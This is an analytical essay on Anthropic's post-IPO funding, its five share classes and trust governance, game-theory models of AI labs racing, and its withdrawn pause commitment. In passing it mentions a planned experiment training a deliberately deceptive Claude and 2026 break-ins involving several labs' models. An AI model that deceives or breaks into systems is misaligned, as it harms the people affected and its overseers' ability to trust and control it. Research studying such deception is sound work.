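By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and had $131.7 billion in hand. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the listing and a private sale of shares alongside it brought in about $117 billion more after fees. Added to the money in hand, that makes about $249 billion, not counting what the company has earned or spent since June.

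Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to the final version of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. An early draft listed about half as much, for cloud computing alone. About $70.7 billion of the $900 billion is due in the year from October 2026. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter, and four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, a little less than those payments. Anthropic can easily cover the first year from its cash, but paying for the later years depends on sales growing or investors putting in more money.

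Amazon and Google are both suppliers to Anthropic and shareholders in it. Anthropic owes Amazon $110 billion and Google $114.5 billion under contracts it cannot cancel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's shares and Google 13.4 per cent. An announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, calls Amazon's cloud business Anthropic's "primary cloud provider and training partner". Google supplies chips of its own design and also sells a rival family of models, Gemini.

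Some of Anthropic's suppliers also lend to it or invest in it. Before the listing, Anthropic could ask Google for another $20 billion, subject to conditions. Google then bought about $10 billion of shares, which left $10 billion that Anthropic could still request. The chip maker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received its chips and put them to use, and it paid half of that at the listing. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers Anthropic loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of shares.

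Google and AMD gave up some leverage by paying early, but they keep some through the money they have not yet paid. The suppliers also have contractual rights if Anthropic misses its rent, but Zinner points out that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

A supplier might not want to rush a model out. Amazon would lose little rent if Anthropic held one model back for six months, because the payments do not depend on use. Amazon would have more reason to worry as a shareholder and as a company that offers Claude to its own cloud customers. It would worry most if the delay made it doubt that Anthropic could pay the remaining bills.

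### The memo on Gulf money

In July 2025 *Wired* published a leaked message to staff in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that Gulf investors had $100 billion or more to spend, and said that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.

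Amodei expected that the hope of further investment would give Gulf governments some soft power over Anthropic, and that they might ask for more than a return on their money. He therefore planned to seek purely financial investment, find out how much Anthropic could raise without making other concessions, and refuse if the investors asked for them.

He also suggested that Anthropic would have behaved differently if its rivals had held back. He had wanted AI companies to keep their largest data centres out of the region, but rivals had gone ahead, and he thought this left Anthropic at a disadvantage that it had to make up somehow. But the disadvantage mattered only because Anthropic had already decided to compete at the frontier, a decision its leaders defend on safety grounds.

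Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead the next one in February 2026. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had so much unspent cash that it could apparently have done without either investment. But Amodei could not have known in 2025 how fast revenue would grow. The money may also have helped Anthropic obtain computing power without being spent on it, because a supplier deciding whether to sign a ten-year contract will look at how much cash its customer has.

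Anthropic's formal safeguards do little to reduce its dependence on investors for future funding. A Gulf fund with no voting rights can still decline to invest in the next round, and the executives who need the money will know that.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, gave the public its first full look at the company's ownership structure. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale.

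| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, along with founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between all holders | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | None |
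| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

General matters include electing the other three directors. Founder LLC can fill those seats even if every other shareholder votes against it. Its members decide by majority how to cast its vote, so any four of them can control the vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

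Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of the company but have no say in any of this. If either sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares and gain votes, but those votes count only within the public's 49.9 per cent.

Founders of other technology companies have kept control by giving their own shares extra votes. Anthropic's arrangement goes further in separating votes from financial stake. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the founders' 50.1 per cent does not depend on how many ordinary shares they own, and new share issues cannot dilute it. They could sell almost all their ordinary shares and still outvote public shareholders.

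For now, the founders have much to gain from a rising share price. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding, including some options, was worth around $20 billion. They have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That would still leave each of them about $4 billion, and a founder who wants to give away as much as possible also has reason to want a high price.

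The trust is different because its members have no shares to protect. When Anthropic created it in 2023, the trust could elect one of the company's five directors. Since February 2026, it has been entitled to elect four of seven. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

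### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Critics wondered whether Amazon and Google might one day supply that majority.

A later forum post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined the company's charter and reached nearly the opposite conclusion: Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers as long as the trust held its Class T stock, and only the trust could decide to give up that stock. The author admitted that this reading "seems crazy". The charter examined in the post predates the founders' and employees' special shares.

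According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust under the 2026 structure. The Class E shares, which give staff votes on special matters, exist for this purpose. An employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

This gives the most influence to the employees who have promised to give the most away. They have less to gain personally from a profitable release than colleagues who plan to keep their shares, so money should sway them less. But a higher share price may still tempt them if they believe it will pay for more malaria nets, and the OpenAI Foundation's directors face the same temptation with their grants.

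Stokel-Walker calls changing the structure in any other way "wickedly tricky", because several parties would have to agree. Public shareholders cannot start the process against the founders' wishes. The arrangement is therefore stable as long as the founders, the staff and the trust want roughly the same thing.

The founders keep control until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so if four of the seven left, two of the remaining three could direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

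When the founders' share expires, so do the employees' special shares. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the other three directors, and the trust would keep its four seats. The trust would be at its strongest because the founders and staff could no longer overrule it. thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on.

Other defences take effect at that point. According to KSL, the board would split into three groups, each serving three-year terms, so that a hostile investor could not replace all the elected directors in one year. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share ending up with someone who does not share its mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose.

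### A dispute over one model

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that would earn $10 billion in its first year. The four directors elected by the trust think its safeguards against use in cyberattacks are too weak and want to hold it back. The founders, including the chief executive, think the safeguards are good enough.

The first difficulty is that a decision about releasing a dangerous model may not reach the board. Executives run the company from day to day, and the prospectus does not make clear who has the final word on such a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board. OpenAI's agreement with California, by contrast, names a committee that can halt a release. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the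 head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee would at least give the directors a way to ask about the model before its launch.

If the four do find out in time, they could vote four to three to withhold the model, because Delaware law puts a company's business under the direction of its board. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they would have to weigh the lost $10 billion against the mission, and one nervous director could lawfully decide that the money outweighs the mission.

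The trust also has a majority of only one seat, four to three. Filling one of its four seats requires an additional approval, according to Zinner. If that seat fell vacant and the approval was not given, the board could split three to three.

The founders could not vote the four directors out, because only the trust can remove them. They could replace the other three, but that would not change the result. They could use their 50.1 per cent to pass a resolution in favour of releasing the model, but shareholders in a Delaware company cannot normally order the board to launch a product.

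The chief executive might then delay or refuse. The trust could not dismiss him itself. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust has power only through the directors it elects. Those directors could dismiss him. If they did, Anthropic would be in the position OpenAI was in on 17 November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman.

People who knew the structure well have disagreed about whether a dismissal like Sam Altman's at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's investors and customers put this question to its general counsel, Brian Israel, after Altman's dismissal, and he told them it could not. When TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* asked Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, she replied,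 "Yes, I think we could." Israel's answer was the stronger one in 2023, when the trust elected only one director, but Hadfield's is stronger now that it elects four.

The founders could fight back in two ways. They could threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them, as Altman's supporters did. Or they could ask the employees to join them in overruling the trust, whereas OpenAI's staff had no legal way to overrule their board. The second option is less destructive, and so easier to use, because nobody has to resign and the company keeps working.

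The result would probably depend on how long the directors wanted to wait and why. Founders who care about safety might accept a month's delay for further testing, even if they thought it unnecessary, because a public fight would hurt them more. If the directors wanted to withhold the model indefinitely, the founders would have a strong reason to appeal to the staff. If employees had seen the evidence and agreed with the directors, they could refuse to help the founders, and the trust would win. If they sided with the founders, the trustees could do little except resign and explain why.

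Anthropic's structure therefore gives its employees something close to a casting vote. One of the "murkier" questions, according to the *Los Angeles Times* columnist Michael Hiltzik, is what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety. The formal powers are fairly easy to list, but nobody outside the company can say how its 5,300 employees would use theirs.

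### What Anthropic told its investors

According to The Straits Times, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its unusual structure may cost investors money, even in the long run, and lower the value of its Class A shares. It adds that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose. It also lists competition among the pressures that could pull it away from its mission.

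Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they tend to include every danger their lawyers can think of. The warnings are therefore weak evidence of how often Anthropic would sacrifice revenue. They may still be useful in the dispute described above, because a shareholder who objects when directors withhold a profitable model will find it hard to claim that the company gave no warning.

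In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's business plan depends on "closing the loop", which means using AI to speed up the research that produces better AI, and Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Automated AI research is also among the developments that most worry people who study catastrophic risk, because models might improve faster than anyone can check them. A trustee who wanted to slow this research would be asking the company to give up its main strategy, which is much harder than asking it to postpone a product.

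No allocation of votes can remove the pressure from competitors. Even if Anthropic had no outside shareholders, its founders would still face OpenAI and Google, and if they believed that the slower company would lose, they would still want to automate their research. thezvi notes that Anthropic is prepared to admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants the rest of its proposed slowdown to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic had already dropped an earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, months before it had any public shareholders.

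thezvi also complains that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, in order to look like a normal company. He has a point about the tone. But a prospectus is an odd place to look for passion, and the *Los Angeles Times* found that it does acknowledge that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies do not develop it responsibly.

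### Who holds the power that investors gave up

Supporters think the structure solves the problem that OpenAI's investors exposed. The takeover that Hart and Zingales describe cannot happen while the founders' share exists, and an activist fund that wanted faster releases could not elect any directors. Frazier calls the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we’ve seen."

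Some of this protection is probably worth more than critics allow, because Anthropic's founders can ignore a bad quarter. Executives at listed companies can lose their jobs if the share price falls after a missed quarterly forecast, which gives them a strong motive to release whatever is ready.

Critics reply that somebody still holds the power that investors gave up. Hiltzik says the founders hold it, and he describes their control as "designed to be impregnable". If they put profit or personal ambition ahead of safety, shareholders cannot stop them. The trust is supposed to check the founders, but they helped select the first trustees. Frazier calls relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

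The founders' influence over the trust has weakened since then, because trustees now choose their own successors, but it has not disappeared. Trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint anyone, and one of its members is Daniela Amodei, a founder, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do this committee's job. Amodei can sit on it because the trust's power to elect most of the board, which was meant to keep the founders in check, makes Anthropic a "controlled company" and therefore exempt.

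The trustees may also lack the right expertise. Anthropic wants them to know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. One early trustee was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. thezvi thinks the trust now looks like a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety. A former central banker may be very good at resisting pressure from markets and politicians, which is a large part of the job, but he would need independent technical advice to tell whether a model's safeguards were too weak. A trust that relied on Anthropic's executives for that advice would be in the same position as the OpenAI board that learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

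The forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a harsher view, from a critic who argues that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety bodies do. The critic describes the trust and the board as weak, opaque and open to influence from investors. The charge of investor influence is the least convincing after the listing, at least if it refers to votes, because Amazon and Google cannot vote on general matters and public shareholders cannot win such a vote.

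The charge is stronger if it refers to contracts. A supplier can write conditions into a financing agreement, and neither the trust nor the founders can cancel the $70.7 billion that falls due within a year. If a supplier did use this leverage, it would probably do so in private talks with executives, and the trustees might never hear of it. Anthropic could reduce that danger by giving the trust the right to see any major supplier's contract before the company signs it.

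The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue the directors for neglecting the mission. They now need only $2 million of shares, or about 24,000 at the offer price. While Anthropic was private, they needed 2 per cent of the shares, which would have cost about $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation reported before the listing. A charity or a few worried individuals could now afford to bring such a case. They would probably lose, but the directors would have to explain in court how they had weighed the mission against shareholders' financial interests. An investor who thought Anthropic was being too careful could sue on the same terms.

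## Why would a developer that puts safety first still race?

Anthropic's founders can outvote every public shareholder, but they don't control what OpenAI and Google do. Even a developer with no investors, whose leaders wanted only to prevent a catastrophe, might decide to hurry, depending largely on what it believed about its rivals.

### Two careful labs that distrust each other

In an invented example, two labs are each building a very powerful AI system, and only the system that comes first can cause a catastrophe. Neither lab cares about profit or fame. Each thinks its own system would carry a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe if it built carefully and 10 per cent if it hurried. Each trusts its rival less, and puts the risk from the rival's system at 10 per cent if the rival is careful and 20 per cent if it hurries. If both work at the same pace, each comes first half the time. If only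 one hurries, it comes first 90 per cent of the time.

If both labs are careful, each faces a risk of 7.5 per cent, halfway between 5 and 10 per cent. If only the rival hurries, a lab's risk rises to 18.5 per cent, because it has a 90 per cent chance of living with the rival's system, which carries a 20 per cent risk, and a 10 per cent chance of living with its own, which carries a 5 per cent risk.

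| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| This lab is careful | 7.5% | 18.5% |
| This lab hurries | 10% | 15% |

Each lab does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or hurries. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. With these figures, a lab should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a 58 per cent chance that its rival will be.

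Now only one belief changes. Each lab decides that the rival's system would carry a 20 per cent risk at any pace, perhaps because it thinks the rival's safety methods don't work.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| This lab is careful | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| This lab hurries | 11% | 15% |

The labs now face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best by hurrying whatever the other does, although both would prefer the 12.5 per cent risk they would face if both were careful to the 15 per cent they end up with. This happens once each lab puts the risk of the rival's careful system above about 16 per cent. Distrust alone can therefore make two well-meaning labs race, and a promise by the rival to go slowly won't stop them.

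Rival developers might find it easier to stop altogether. A philosophy teacher's forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, compares building superintelligence with not building it. If one developer has stopped, the other does best to stop too whenever p, the chance that a system causes a catastrophe, is greater than W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is how bad a catastrophe would be. This threshold is 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, so an agreement to stop can last without punishments as long as each side can check that the other has stopped.

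Distrust does less damage when a rival has stopped, because there is then no rival system to worry about. If both labs instead carry on carefully, each must accept a 50% chance that the other's system will come first.

### Racing to the precipice

Many economists and AI researchers start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses its level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

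A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gains e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its precautions alone, the gain and the loss are equal:

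s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from its own carelessness. Enmity between teams also makes the race more dangerous because it makes winning more attractive. A large µ makes the race safer because it means a team gains much more from skill than from cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

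| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak drops precautions to compensate, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. A leader with a comfortable lead has room to be careful. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own. Extra teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to drop precautions.

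If enmity (e) is 0, every team takes full precautions. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model race because they don't want a rival to succeed, whereas the two invented labs race because they expect a rival to fail. In practice a developer may have both reasons, and enmity need not be selfish, since a lab might fear that a rival would hand a perfectly controllable AI to a dictator.

### What later models change

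In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a catastrophe hurts every team equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) singles out this assumption. Later models make the same assumption but reach opposite conclusions about whether fear of a catastrophe slows anyone down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, developers race however large the potential catastrophe. Each developer would suffer it whether or not it went first, so the catastrophe does not affect the choice to race.

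Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that a high enough danger ends the race. They model two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is high, the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study is one in which the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up. The leader does this out of self-interest, since a disaster would end its profits. At levels of danger in between, either outcome is possible, as in a stag hunt. The models differ mainly in whether a firm's pause can change what happens next. In this one, the firms watch each other and respond, so waiting can be in a firm's interest.

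That also explains why Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. Real developers can respond to each other many times, so their assumption seems more realistic. Teams that make one irreversible choice may still be safer if they don't know each other's progress.

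Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure why labs race. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

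These outcomes differ because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and because arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. If speed no longer helped a lab win the prize, the labs would take 55 months and the risk would fall to 12 per cent. If each lab counted all the danger it caused but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33 per cent. The share of the difference in risk that each cause explains depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, competition for the prize explains about 65 per cent.

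Gan calls these figures illustrative. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. The case for slowing down also depends on safety researchers learning something useful in the extra months. If they learn nothing, delay only prolongs exposure to danger, and in Gan's model even a common rule would not slow the labs.

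In this model, a lab that didn't care about the prize would have much less reason to hurry. But a lab that distrusts its rivals wants to win for the sake of safety, so it may act just as it would if it wanted the money.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that, in markets with many competitors, firms may race even when they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm that had dropped out as hard as one still racing, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

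The models differ on whether one lab's restraint leads others to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to do so when a firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large compared with what each lab would keep anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. With three labs, the response changes when the prize is three times that amount. One lab slowing down alone would achieve much less than a rule that applied to every lab, even after its rivals had adjusted.

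All these models assume that developers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the race would end. Under the rules given in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe player earned 1.0 per round against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe player earned 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2.0 against an unsafe one. The race lasted nine rounds on average. Each unsafe choice added to a risk that only the player who made it faced.

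In the experiment, players' early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe development, so a taste for risk doesn't fully explain it. But unsafe play earned more in every round and no player could cause a catastrophe for anyone else, so the experiment is better evidence about ambitious developers than about conscientious ones.

### "If we stop, someone worse leads"

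Developers usually defend racing by arguing that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company does, and that whoever leads will have great influence over how it turns out. They conclude that a careful company should try to lead, because if it stopped, a less careful one would take its place. Sam Altman made a version of this argument before OpenAI existed. In a 2015 email that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit, he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

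Anthropic's founders also argued that safety research needs advanced models. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Vox in 2023 that the difficulty of experimenting on the most advanced models was badly holding back this research. One of his colleagues was planning to train a deliberately deceptive version of Claude to see whether standard methods would remove the deception. Such an experiment needs a capable model, which is expensive. Vox's reporter observed that a company's claim to need billions of dollars for safety research could seem "more than a little self-serving".

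Dario Amodei also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a leading company's safety practices because their customers, staff and regulators ask why they haven't. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's first one in September 2023. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main reason.

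These arguments require different things of a company. To run experiments, it needs a model near the frontier, but it doesn't need to lead or sell the model widely. To set an example, it needs rivals to take it seriously, and a close second might manage that. Only the claim about influence requires it to come first. In 2022 Amodei said that Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art but not race ahead. That position fits the arguments about research and example much better than trying to take the lead would.

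### Does a careful newcomer help?

A newcomer gives every existing lab another rival. In Gan's model, two racing labs take 27.7 months and face a 53 per cent risk. A third lab cuts the time to 18 months and raises the risk to 75 per cent, and a fourth brings them to 14.6 months and 81 per cent. These figures assume that extra labs add danger only by making everyone go faster. If each lab instead brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, with up to five labs.

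Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, even when the total stays fixed.

A careful newcomer therefore has to remove more risk than its arrival creates. It could do so if another company would have taken its place anyway, or if its safety research helped everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project could make private firms more careful. But such a project would put safety ahead of speed, which is hard for a company that has to keep up with OpenAI to pay for its computers.

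### Who is the careful one?

Each of the two invented labs thinks its own system is the safer one, so they cannot both be right. Suppose each lab instead thought its rival's system carried the same risk as its own, 5 per cent if built carefully and 10 per cent if hurried. Being careful rather than hurrying would then cut the risk a lab faces from 9.5 to 5 per cent if its rival is careful, and from 10 to 9.5 per cent if its rival hurries. Each lab would do best to be careful whatever its rival did, so there would be no dilemma.

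If one lab really is much safer, it may be right to hurry. With the figures that produce the prisoner's dilemma, hurrying while its rival is careful would lower the risk from 12.5 to 11 per cent. But its rival can make the same case just as sincerely, and at most one lab can be the safest. People who chose to work at a lab and see its precautions every day, but know little about other labs' precautions, are likely to overrate its safety. OpenAI's founders thought the world needed an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders later thought it needed an alternative to OpenAI.

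The break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models in 2026 should also make every lab less sure of its own safety. A lab whose model was involved should hesitate to assume that its own hurried system is twice as safe as a rival's, though the break-ins don't prove that the companies are equally careful. Outside evaluators who tested every lab in the same way could compare their safety better than the labs themselves.

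### Is there a prize for coming first?

The case for hurrying is much weaker if both hypothetical labs put their systems into use and either system could cause a catastrophe. In the more distrustful version, each lab thinks its rival's system carries a 20 per cent risk at any pace. Assuming the two systems' risks are independent, each lab would put the total risk at 24 per cent if it is careful and 28 per cent if it hurries, so even a very distrustful lab should be careful.

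It may also be hard to use a lead in AI to control what others do. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list this as a separate obstacle for a US government project that tried to win the race. A company would probably find it even harder, because it has no army and must obey its government.

Models that don't fix the size of the prize give less pessimistic results. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the loser of a race that ends safely receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. If W is close to 0, the loser receives almost as much as the winner. Gan finds that if a head start counted for half as much, three labs would take 29 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 per cent.

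Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may release AI too early when the first mover gains an advantage, but may also wait too long so that they can learn from a rival's experiments at no cost.

Coming first may still bring a lasting advantage. If AI systems can speed up the research that produces better ones, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could catch up. A lab that sees even a modest chance of this may think it worth racing to keep a rival from gaining such a lead. But it should then say how it would use its own lead to make the world safer, because coming first does not by itself stop the runner-up from releasing a dangerous system a few months later.

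### When "someone else will" becomes an excuse

People outside the AI industry make the replacement argument too. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then the British foreign secretary, opposed suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia, arguing that less scrupulous countries would quickly step in. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) use his speech as an example of what they call "replacement logic" and describe experiments they ran to test whether this reasoning changes what people do.

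In the main experiment, 124 people each decided alone whether to receive €10 and have a healthy mouse killed, or to receive nothing and save it. Another 128 people faced the same choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group and all members choosing at the same time. If even one member chose the money, all eight mice died. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them, though participants learned this only afterwards.

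A significantly larger share of people chose the money in groups than alone, and people were more likely to choose it when they thought their choice was less likely to matter. Every mouse in the group condition died, but the rule alone could have produced that result. In an earlier mouse experiment, 46 per cent of people deciding alone chose the money, according to HCEO's *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2016). At that rate, all eight members of a group would refuse less than 1 per cent of the time. The increase in individual willingness to kill is therefore more informative than the number of mice that died.

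In that earlier experiment, more than 70 per cent of people were willing to kill a mouse when they traded in a market. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later found that the difference between markets and individual decisions disappeared when people in both settings repeated the choice. The effect of groups seems more robust. Falk and colleagues found it again when participants chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. When people repeated the choice, they became more selfish in groups but not when they chose alone.

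In another version, people chose in turn and could see what others had done. Once someone had taken the money, hardly anyone after them chose the charity. A safety-minded developer whose rival has already released a risky model is in a similar position.

Someone who takes the money because the mice will die anyway may be reasoning correctly about consequences. But some people seem to look for that situation. Falk and Szech (2016) let participants choose the probability that a mouse would die and paid them in proportion to it. More than 30 per cent chose a probability between certain death and certain survival, which let them take some of the money without being sure they had killed a mouse. Their response times and feelings of remorse suggest that most of them had a troubled conscience.

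Social norms may limit the excuse that a rival would do the same thing anyway. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir tested in a series of experiments whether people behave more selfishly when a competitor could take the same profit if they refused. In a 2017 working paper with the same title, they concluded that people did not use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to be selfish when no norm existed. In the published version, they say only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. If it does, developers would find it harder to point to their rivals in an industry where everyone thought it disgraceful to release an inadequately tested model.

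A leading AI company also has less reason to call itself powerless than one person in a group of eight. No single member could save the mice if anyone else took the money, but the danger from AI increases with the pace of the race. Because only a few labs are at the frontier, each can change that pace somewhat, even if a lab that slows down alone achieves far less than it would like.

If a developer believes it is racing only because its rivals are, it should welcome a limit that binds them all. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called for slower development in September 2026 and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon supported him. Their support is welcome, but it does not establish their motives. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm may want common rules simply because they would relieve the pressure to keep up.

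## Have AI companies dropped safety commitments because of their rivals?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop unilaterally when it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework that sets out which safeguards it thinks a dangerous model needs. This was about seven months before Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for the change, so of the industry's broken promises, this is the one that strategic compulsion is most likely to explain.

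### What the old policy promised

Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic tested its models against capability thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model crossed this threshold, or Anthropic couldn't show that the model was safely below it, the company had to apply safeguards called ASL-3. These included filters against misuse and enough security to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

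If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If it couldn't do that, it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights. It also promised to pause the training of any equally capable model until its security met the standard.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own safety requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. The justification was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered them, Anthropic would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to act.

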